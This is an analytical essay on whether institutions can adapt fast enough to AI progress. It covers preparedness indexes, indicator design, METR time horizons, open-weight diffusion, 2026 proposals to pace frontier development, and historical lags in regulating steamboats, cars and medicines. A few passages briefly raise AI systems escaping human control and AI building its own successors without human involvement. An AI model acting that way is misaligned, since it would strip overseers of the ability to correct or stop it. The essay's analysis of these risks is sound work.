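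The parts of the index differed greatly in how well they predicted deaths. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with a country's mortality ratio, compared with −0.03 for emergency response operations and −0.12 for practising response plans. Risk environment was also the only category whose link with deaths held for all three sets of death estimates. The United States still came first overall in the 2021 edition, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked 30th for risk environment and had the 41st-lowest mortality ratio.

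Defenders of such measures reply that they are meant to find gaps. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* argues that capacity helps only if leaders use it and the public trusts those leaders, and that existing scores capture neither condition well. It also points out that comparing countries at a single time is a poor way to judge whether an intervention works. This is a serious limitation for tracking adaptation to AI, because adaptation is a change within a society. Even a strong correlation between scores and outcomes across countries would not show that a country became safer when its score rose from 60 to 70.

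### Climate plans and AI readiness

Climate negotiators have worked on measuring adaptation for much longer than AI researchers have. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a Global Goal on Adaptation, but governments didn't agree on 11 targets for it until the COP28 climate summit in 2023. At COP30 in Belém, in November 2025, they adopted 59 indicators to track progress towards those targets (OECD, *What was agreed in Belém and why does it matter?*, 2026).

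According to the research institute IDDRI, 78 experts spent two years reducing several thousand possible indicators of climate adaptation to 100. Governments then cut the list again. The institute's *Adaptation at COP 30* (Tanguy, Buffet and Magnan, 2025) reports that several countries called the result unacceptable. LSE's *COP30 agrees on framework to track global climate resilience* adds that negotiators substantially changed many of the experts' indicators, and that these will be difficult to put into practice. The COP30 presidency says their use is voluntary. In June 2026, the OECD still expected that governments might want key points clarified.

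The agricultural research partnership CGIAR lists measuring progress and comparing outcomes between countries among the long-standing difficulties. Checking whether a government has published a flood plan avoids both, and an official in another country can do it. To show that the plan reduced harm, someone has to estimate how much damage a flood would have done without it, then do the same for a country with different rivers and houses. This helps explain why trackers have better records of what governments decided than of what happened to the people at risk.

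General indexes of AI readiness are reasonable guides to adoption, but they mostly don't measure how well a society would cope with AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores countries on digital infrastructure, workforce skills, innovation and regulation, while the consultancy Oxford Insights ranks governments on how ready they are to use AI in public services. Some of what raises a country's score may also increase its exposure to harm. Gandhi and colleagues list internet use, which reaches 97.1% of Australians, as a source of vulnerability, but a readiness index would normally count it as a strength. These indexes also give higher scores for things that rich countries have more of, so they could easily repeat the problem that Jang and colleagues found in the pandemic index.

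### What a good indicator needs

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether its hospitals are getting better at recovering from AI-assisted attacks. It could disconnect a copy of a hospital's systems without warning and time how long staff take to restore patient records from backups. This would be a better measure than the number of hospitals with a recovery plan, because the pandemic results give little reason to trust that number as a guide to how well hospitals would recover.

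The first round of drills provides a baseline. If the typical hospital takes five days in 2027 and two days on the same test in 2028, it has improved, whatever its position in an international ranking. If attackers learn to corrupt backups, the ministry should add a new drill and keep running the old one.

A baseline does not show how much improvement is enough, so the ministry also needs a threshold. It should set one before seeing any results, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose a threshold that most hospitals had already met. It might decide that 90% of hospitals must recover within 24 hours, because surgeons would otherwise have to cancel urgent operations. Gandhi and colleagues had no such figure for Australia as a whole.

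An assessment of preparedness also has to report how old its data are. The Australian assessment came out in 2025, but its figure for the share of businesses taking measures against cyber threats (70%) comes from a survey for 2021–22, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A three-year delay may be tolerable for the number of hospital beds, which changes slowly, but in AI it can span several generations of models. Data on COVID-19 deaths needed years of correction before researchers could use them to judge the index. If the delay is published, readers can at least work out which AI systems the hospitals faced when the ministry ran its drills.

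Hospitals will try to look good when their preparedness is measured, particularly if money depends on the result. They could easily write a better plan, just as a company can publish more documents about safety. Unannounced drills, run by outsiders at randomly chosen hospitals, are harder to game, although staff might still neglect other kinds of emergency to prepare for the kind inspectors test.

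Finally, the ministry should check that drill times predict something patients care about. After real attacks, it can compare each hospital's earlier drill time with how many operations the hospital cancelled, adjusting for size and budget so that it does not mistake wealth for preparation. If hospitals with fast drill times cancel just as many operations as those with slow ones, the ministry should drop the indicator.

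This last check requires a fair number of real attacks. There will probably be enough ransomware attacks, but engineered pandemics will hopefully be too rare. For such rare disasters, the closest substitute is a realistic test of a single safeguard, such as placing disguised orders for dangerous DNA and counting how many the suppliers agree to fill.

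## How much time does AI progress leave for a response?

A hospital that recovers from attacks faster every year may still be falling behind if the attackers' AI is improving more quickly. This makes a measure of adaptation hard to interpret without a measure of AI progress.

### The length of task an AI can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take, then gives AI models the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*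 explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown very quickly. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's models could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Across the field, the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything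 longer.

The estimates were already noisy by then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model with the 12-hour horizon. At a doubling time of four months, going from the low end of that range to the high end would take more than a year. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

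METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but models were weaker on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

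A similar gap appears in real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

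Society may therefore have more time to respond to AI in office work than METR's chart suggests. The chart is probably a better guide to hacking, because METR tests cybersecurity skills directly and an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked.

### What a three-year delay costs

Suppose a government takes 36 months to go from noticing a problem to having a response that works, which would be far quicker than the response to smoking. If time horizons double every seven months, they will double about five times in that period and grow 35-fold. If they double every three and a half months, which is near the fast end of recent estimates, they will double about ten times and grow more than 1,000-fold, because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor.

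| Response lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3-fold | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 116-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 512-fold | about 1,250-fold |

If officials began work when AI could do one-hour tasks, then by the time they finished it could do 35-hour tasks in the slow case and tasks of more than 1,000 hours in the fast case. To finish before task length had grown fourfold, they would need to take less than 14 months in the slow case and less than seven in the fast case.

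A 35-fold longer time horizon does not make the average use of AI 35 times as dangerous, and equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some responses also stay useful for longer as AI improves. A duty to report serious incidents applies however capable the system is, while a rule that bans a list of specific abilities may be out of date before it takes effect.

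The doubling time also changes. In EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR says AI itself probably drove much of the acceleration at Anthropic, though it has no decisive evidence. A government that planned its response around the seven-month trend would have had less time than it expected once the doubling time fell to four months.

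### From the frontier to everyone else

For misuse, the deadline is when a capability reaches the people who would misuse it. A company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can't recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can also remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. The gap seems somewhat longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

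Luck may make the measured gap between open and closed models look longer than it is. As *How far behind are open models?* explains, the first model to pass a given score has often had a slightly lucky test. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to be lucky. The gap also can't be measured until an open model catches up, so for a capability that appeared last month, it can only be forecast. For example, DeepSeek R1, an open model, took 4.3 months to match a score that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached first, but nobody knew that number until R1 caught up.

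Capabilities also spread because they get cheaper, by about fortyfold a year on OpenAI's estimate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

This is why Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced models from controls on a particular capability. Training the most advanced models takes more and more computing power, so a government can watch the few companies that have enough. But the computing power needed for a given capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon needing less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces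 of uranium.

Toner proposes using the delay before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when it is widely available. If nobody recognises the danger until a frontier model displays the capability, and an open-weight model catches up six months later, society has six months to prepare. If testing had given a clear warning a year earlier, society would have had 18 months.

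Governments and companies can therefore make the buffer end later by delaying wide availability, for instance by keeping the newest models private for longer. They can also make it start earlier by forecasting better, with trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work. Toner thought the buffer for one threat had already started when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

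Even specialists find AI progress hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of that year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate came out, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. If officials make the same kind of mistake, the buffer will open later than they planned.

Six months is enough time to buy protective equipment or give defenders early access to a new model, but probably not to retrain the staff of every water company. Toner accepts that some buffers may be too short. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

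She limits the idea to misuse. Societies have long experience with people abusing powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control. A buffer also protects people only while a dangerous capability is still in relatively careful hands. If a developer loses control of its own most advanced model, the danger begins at the frontier, and the open-weight lag gives nobody any extra time.

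### When problems arrive faster than answers

Toner is also pessimistic about several threats arriving together. Suppose a new problem arrives every six months, and a regulator needs 24 months to deal with each but has enough staff to work on three at once. Every two years, four problems arrive and the regulator solves three, so the backlog grows by one.

The delays accumulate, and after ten years five problems are waiting. The regulator solves one every eight months on average, so the next problem to arrive will wait 40 months before anyone starts on it, and people will wait more than five years for a solution.

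The number of problems a regulator must be able to handle at once is

problems arriving per month × months needed for each = 1/6 × 24 = 4.

With a fourth team, this regulator would keep up without handling any case faster. It would also need some spare capacity, because real problems don't arrive at regular intervals. If problems came every three months, it would need eight teams.

Extra teams would remove the queue, but each response would still take 24 months. People would be exposed to the problem throughout, while AI time horizons grew 64-fold at the four-month doubling time. To shorten that exposure, the regulator would have to work faster, perhaps with AI's help, or write rules that cover several problems at once. The calculation also treats the teams as independent, but they could all need the same few experts or the same slot in a legislature's timetable.

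### Does the economy have a speed limit?

Some people claim more broadly that an economy can adjust only so fast, and that AI progress faster than this brings disruption without benefits. The argument became popular in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 within months of ChatGPT. Contracts, university courses and governments last for years, so by this reasoning the economy would need five to ten years to adjust to ChatGPT alone. It would follow that OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back until about 2030 with little loss to anyone.

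Most users don't have to adapt to each generation of AI before using the next, though the argument depends on society doing so. A company that starts using AI in 2026 can buy a 2026 model without first reorganising itself around a 2022 one, much as some countries adopted mobile phones without building many landlines.

Anthropic's figures also count against the strong version. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the amount grew faster once models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and few organisations are as eager to use AI as an AI company. Even so, at least one organisation benefited from new generations of models within months.

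However, Anthropic ran into a limit because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a project takes eight days of writing and two of review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the project takes three days instead of ten, and it would still take two days even if the writing were instantaneous.

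Speed limits therefore differ from one process to another and change when people reorganise the work. Nobody has measured one for the economy as a whole, and the figure of five to ten years is a guess based on how long people keep jobs and politicians stay in office. A weaker version of the argument still holds, for adaptation more than for adoption. A business can choose to skip a generation of AI, but skipping it doesn't protect people from fraudsters who use it. Protecting people also depends heavily on steps that AI does little to shorten, such as elections, trials and public consultations.

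### The 2026 proposals to slow down

AI developers could slow down if institutions can't adapt much faster. Several developers called for something like this in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. As chief executive of Anthropic, Amodei has some influence over how fast AI advances.

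The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm that published the June essay, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research can keep up. It did not say for how long. It expected that Anthropic would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would require companies in several countries to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic points out that verification systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." Arranging a slowdown would therefore take time too.

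The "Pacing the Frontier" statement calls on governments to start an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed it and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Pacing could delay development long enough for any institution to respond, but the statement calls only for developing the ability to do this.

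Amodei's first essay on the pace of AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, on governments and industry to manage the pace together, and on the United States to coordinate with China on safety. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to stop AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would meanwhile voluntarily wait 14 days.

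Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary offer of a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six generations separate self-improving AI from a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which is at most a year and a half.

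Fourteen days might be just enough for an evaluator who gets immediate access to a new model to measure its time horizon, which METR says typically takes at least one to two weeks. No legislature could act on the result in the time left. The wait also applies only to AI research, so it would not by itself delay the model's release or give a school or a bank longer to prepare for it.

The longer wait could matter more. Suppose a new frontier model arrives every four months and each one doubles the time horizon. If every wait delayed the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time to about four and a half months, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to seven, roughly the old trend. With the 90-day wait, the time horizon would grow 35-fold during a 36-month response, instead of 512-fold. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working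 with older models during the wait, and a three-year process would still fall far behind. Much would depend on the agency's power to extend the wait. It would have to decide whether to use that power within 60 to 90 days, which is less time than most regulators need to finish a consultation.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The open-weight lag gives a rough idea of how much time one company could gain by stopping alone. If even open models are about four months behind, rivals who kept up their pace would probably reach the point where the leader stopped within that time. Four months is longer than 84 days but shorter than almost any lawmaking process. To gain more time, a unilateral halt would have to lead others to stop as well,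 which is what its supporters hope.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. With no set date for raising it, the limit could last for two months or ten years, so it could in principle give even the slowest institution time to adapt. Whether it would depends on which safeguards count. If companies need only show that their own models behave well, they could raise the limit before any hospital has tested its backups.

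## How fast did laws and regulators respond to earlier technologies?

Steamboats, cotton mills, cars, aeroplanes and medicines all harmed people long before government rules protected anyone. In most cases, the first law came years or decades after the first deaths and did little. Sometimes the harm per use was falling anyway, for reasons that had little to do with legislation.

### Where the idea of a lag comes from

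In 1922 the sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the period after technology and other material conditions change but before laws and customs catch up. According to the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, his best-known example was that cars could travel fast before road builders had adapted to their speed.

Ogburn also tried to measure how far US law on compensation for injured workers lagged behind industrialization. Accidents were rare in small workshops, and a worker could sue a negligent employer. Factories and railways made accidents common, but employers could defeat a lawsuit by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk, been careless or been hurt by a fellow worker's mistake. Between 1910 and 1915, most industrial states replaced this system with nearly automatic compensation. Ogburn had no early accident records, so he applied a 1913 death rate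 of about one per thousand workers a year to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. That gave 3,500 deaths a year, which he thought was enough to justify a law, and he put the lag at about half a century.

This figure depends on a judgment about how many deaths justify a law. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* notes that critics called the concept of lag subjective, and argues that it stayed popular because it let social scientists appear impartial while taking sides. Counting from 1884, when Germany adopted workers' compensation, would shorten the American lag to about 31 years.

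The Collingridge dilemma is one reason why such lags might be hard to avoid. David Collingridge wrote of new technologies in 1980, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that researchers cite the dilemma more often than they engage with it.

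A related idea, the pacing problem, is that innovation increasingly outpaces the law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay on a blog that opposes most regulation of technology, quotes Larry Downes's version: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The essay accepts that the problem is real but predicts that societies will muddle through, as they have before.

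*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that societies have managed to control some technologies, which would be impossible if the Collingridge dilemma were taken literally. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine may surprise rival manufacturers, but chemists already know what its exhaust will do to people's lungs.

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) argues that the phrase "law lags technology" conflates four problems. A technology may need a new law, as railways did. It may leave people unsure how an old law applies, as when lawyers asked whether computer data counted as writing for the purposes of a will. An old law may cover too much or too little. Britain's 1865 law for steam-powered road vehicles required someone to walk ahead with a red flag, and its successors applied to early motorists until 1896.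 Finally, the reason for a law may have disappeared.

The delay before a new law has a natural starting date only when a new law is needed. Judges can settle legal uncertainty without a new statute, so counts of statutes would miss that response, and so would counts of AI laws.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that societies legislate too quickly. In its account, new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then brittle laws that protect established companies, when the general principles of the common law would have been enough. Ogburn's case is a problem for this view, because the common law already applied to industrial accidents and handled them badly. In one New York study of 902 accidents, 44% of the injured received nothing from their employers, not even medical expenses.

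### Seven cases

The table gives the date when people first clearly recognised the harm or, for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), the possibility of harm. Several dates are debatable.

| Case | First wide use | First recognised harm | First law | First law that worked | Years from harm to working law | Change in harm per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1820s | 1816 | 1826 (Alabama), 1838 (federal) | 1852 | 36 | Explosions per mile fell about 80% before the 1852 law, then a further 74% |
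| Textile mills, Britain | 1780s | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 | No reliable series |
| Cars, US | 1910s | 1899 | 1901 (Connecticut) | 1966, arguably | 67 | Deaths per mile fell 89% from 1909 to 1961, and 78% from 1966 to 2024 |
| Civil aviation, US | 1920s | 1908 | 1911 (Connecticut), 1926 (federal) | 1926 or 1938 | 18 or 30 | Large long-term fall |
| Medicines, US | Before 1840 | 1840s | 1848 (imports), 1906 (labels) | 1938 | About 90 | No single series |
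| Recombinant DNA, US | 1970s | 1973 (feared) | 1976 (guidelines) | 1976 | 3 | No known harm before or after |
| CFCs (ozone), worldwide | 1930s | 1974 | 1975 (Oregon) | 1987, strengthened in 1990 | 13 | Use has almost ended |

Britain regulated work in mills for three decades before it did much to enforce the rules. Doctors who investigated a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester in 1784 criticised the hours that children worked there. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices to 12 hours a day, but it relied on unpaid visitors to check, and mill owners could mostly ignore them. The 1833 act created four paid inspectors and limited children under 13 to nine hours a day in most textile mills. England had no general register of births until 1837, so inspectors often could not tell how old a child was. No good record of injuries per worker exists for these years, so the table lists the 1833 act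 as the first effective law because it was enforced, which is weaker evidence than a fall in harm.

Aviation had an unusual advantage because the industry wanted regulation. Manufacturers and airlines supported the 1926 act, which licensed pilots and required aircraft inspections, because they thought people would otherwise be too frightened to fly. Crashes that killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 added to the pressure for a stronger law, which Congress passed in 1938. According to PBS, US airlines had 48 crashes in 1998, which killed one person in total. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits aviation's safety record to backup systems, standard designs and close tracking of minor failures, which lets airlines learn from faults that killed nobody.

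The first US federal law on medicine labels, passed in 1906, banned false claims about ingredients but let companies sell dangerous drugs. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. A stronger bill, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed in June 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

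The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required evidence that drugs were safe before they were sold, probably prevented a disaster. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring proof that drugs were effective as well as safe, but the 1938 law was already working by then.

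### Steamboat boilers

A boiler heats water inside an iron shell until it turns to steam. If the water runs low, the fire heats bare metal, which weakens and may burst. On the Mississippi and its tributaries, the great majority of steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, but crews kept the fires burning so they could leave quickly.

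Congress responded mostly to disasters. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, the House considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, then let the bill die. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state and were "virtually ineffective", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water in them turned into explosive gas.

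In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed its first safety law that summer. The law required two inspections a year but gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each visit. Inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid them. (This is another case in which lawsuits did little to control a new risk.)

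The next federal law came 14 years later, in 1852. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists the obstacles to regulating steamboats: owners' opposition, disagreement about what caused explosions and doubts about whether Congress had the constitutional power to interfere. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law passed. The law created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The law also let inspectors license engineers and required a safety valve in a locked case, so that crews could not tamper with it.

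*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines records of steamboat explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers. Its figures imply that explosions per mile travelled fell by 90% between 1825 and 1852. Over the same period, annual explosions rose from four to 16 and deaths from 30 to about 240, but people travelled 40 times as far. A newspaper reader who saw only the explosions and deaths would reasonably have concluded that steamboats were becoming more dangerous.

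Explosion rates varied widely from year to year, so averages are a better guide. Explosions per mile fell by about 80% between 1825–29 and 1847–51, and nearly all of that decline happened without an effective law. In the eight years after 1852, the average rate was another 74% lower.

Langlois and his co-authors controlled for the passage of time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, to separate the laws' effects from the trend. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law was associated with about 65% fewer explosions per mile than their model predicted without it. When they tested false dates for the 1852 law, the effect was not statistically significant for 1848 or 1850, and it was weaker for 1854 or 1856. This suggests that something important changed around 1852.

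The law may not have been the only cause of the improvement. Just before it passed, many boats had installed a "doctor pump", which could feed the boilers while the boat was docked. Knowledge was also spreading. The Franklin Institute had printed only 500 separate copies of its report, but in 1849 the Patent Office published long extracts from it in a run of 10,000. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have mattered more than its regulation, but they don't estimate the research's effect, and they think the pressure tests were probably important.

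They also projected the trend from before the law forward. Actual explosions per mile were 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, because the projected rate was falling quickly. The projected rate would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864. On this evidence, the law gave passengers that level of safety roughly a decade sooner. That is a large benefit, but smaller than a simple comparison of explosions before and after the law would suggest.

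### Cars

American road deaths suggest that the date of a law is an even less useful measure of adaptation. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 45.3 in 1909 to 4.9 in 1961. Congress did not authorize federal safety standards for cars until 1966.

The earliest death rates are uncertain because they rely on estimates of how far people drove. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* treats 1923 as the first year with a mileage estimate and gives a rate of 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the federal table gives 21.02. Even measured from 1925, the rate fell 71% by 1961. Annual deaths rose 75% over the same period, from 20,771 to 36,285, because Americans drove six times as far.

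PBS attributes the long decline to better brakes, lights, steering, tyres and roads, and later to safety equipment such as seatbelts. Some of the early improvement probably came from people avoiding the street, as when British parents stopped letting children walk to school alone.

The death rate then stopped falling and rose by 12% between 1961 and 1966, to 5.5, and deaths passed 50,000 a year. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and Congress acted the following year.

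Traffic deaths per mile fell by an average of 3.4% a year in the 36 years before 1961, and by 3.5% a year in the 36 years after the federal traffic safety act of 1966. The similarity doesn't show that the act was useless. The easiest improvements may have been used up by 1961, and the death rate, which rose between 1961 and 1966, might have kept rising without new standards.

Estimates for particular devices are better evidence. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used a statistical model to estimate how many lives were saved by the devices associated with federal standards. The total was more than 600,000 between 1960 and 2012, including more than 330,000 saved by seatbelts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Carmakers would have fitted some of these devices without the standards, so the estimate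 for the devices is an upper limit on the number of lives the standards saved.

Seatbelts also show why a single date is misleading. Federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, but older cars stayed on the road for years, and no state made people wear seatbelts until New York did in 1984. So the response lag for seatbelts runs well past 1966, while the lag for better brakes had ended decades earlier.

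Official accounts credit different responses for the fall in motor-vehicle deaths. The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause* links the 35% fall between 1973 and 1992 to the government's response in the 1960s. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, treats the whole decline since 1925 as a successful public health response. Neither date neatly explains the decline. In 1974 alone, deaths fell by 16% and deaths per mile by 14% after an oil embargo and a new national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress had introduced to save fuel.

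Safety can also get worse again. The death rate rose by 28% between 2014 and 2021, from 1.08 to 1.38 per 100 million miles, even though all the main safety laws were still in place. It then fell to 1.19 in 2024, and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates 1.10 for 2025.

### Two faster responses

In 1973 biologists transferred genes into bacteria, and some of their colleagues worried that a modified organism might escape and cause disease. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause in certain experiments. Scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines, which did not have the force of law, applied to laboratories that took NIH money, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

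*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this speed to how easily the risk could be controlled, even though it was poorly understood. Experts had almost no way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but the risk came from a small community of scientists who depended on public funding. The article acknowledges that the good outcome might have been luck. The danger also may never have been large, and the NIH did relax its rules within a few years. If the experiments would have been harmless without precautions, the guidelines didn't prevent any harm. The case therefore shows that institutions can act before anyone gets hurt, but not that their action saved lives.

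Governments took longer to respond to ozone depletion. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s as refrigerator coolants, and later as propellants for spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Those cuts would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, so in 1990 governments agreed to phase the chemicals out.

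The response to ozone depletion took thirteen years to go from a hypothesis to an international treaty, which is quick compared with the responses to boilers and cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* still counts ozone among the difficult cases, because scientists had discovered an unfamiliar kind of harm from products already in wide use.

Both responses were slow compared with current AI progress. Even in the three years that the recombinant DNA guidelines took, AI time horizons would grow about 500-fold at their recent pace.

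### Early 2020 as a test

In all of these cases the danger grew over years. In early 2020, governments could watch COVID-19 grow exponentially within weeks in public case counts. If infections double every three days, waiting a week to act multiplies them by about five, and waiting three weeks multiplies them by 128. The period is therefore a fairly direct test of whether institutions act early when they can see exponential growth.

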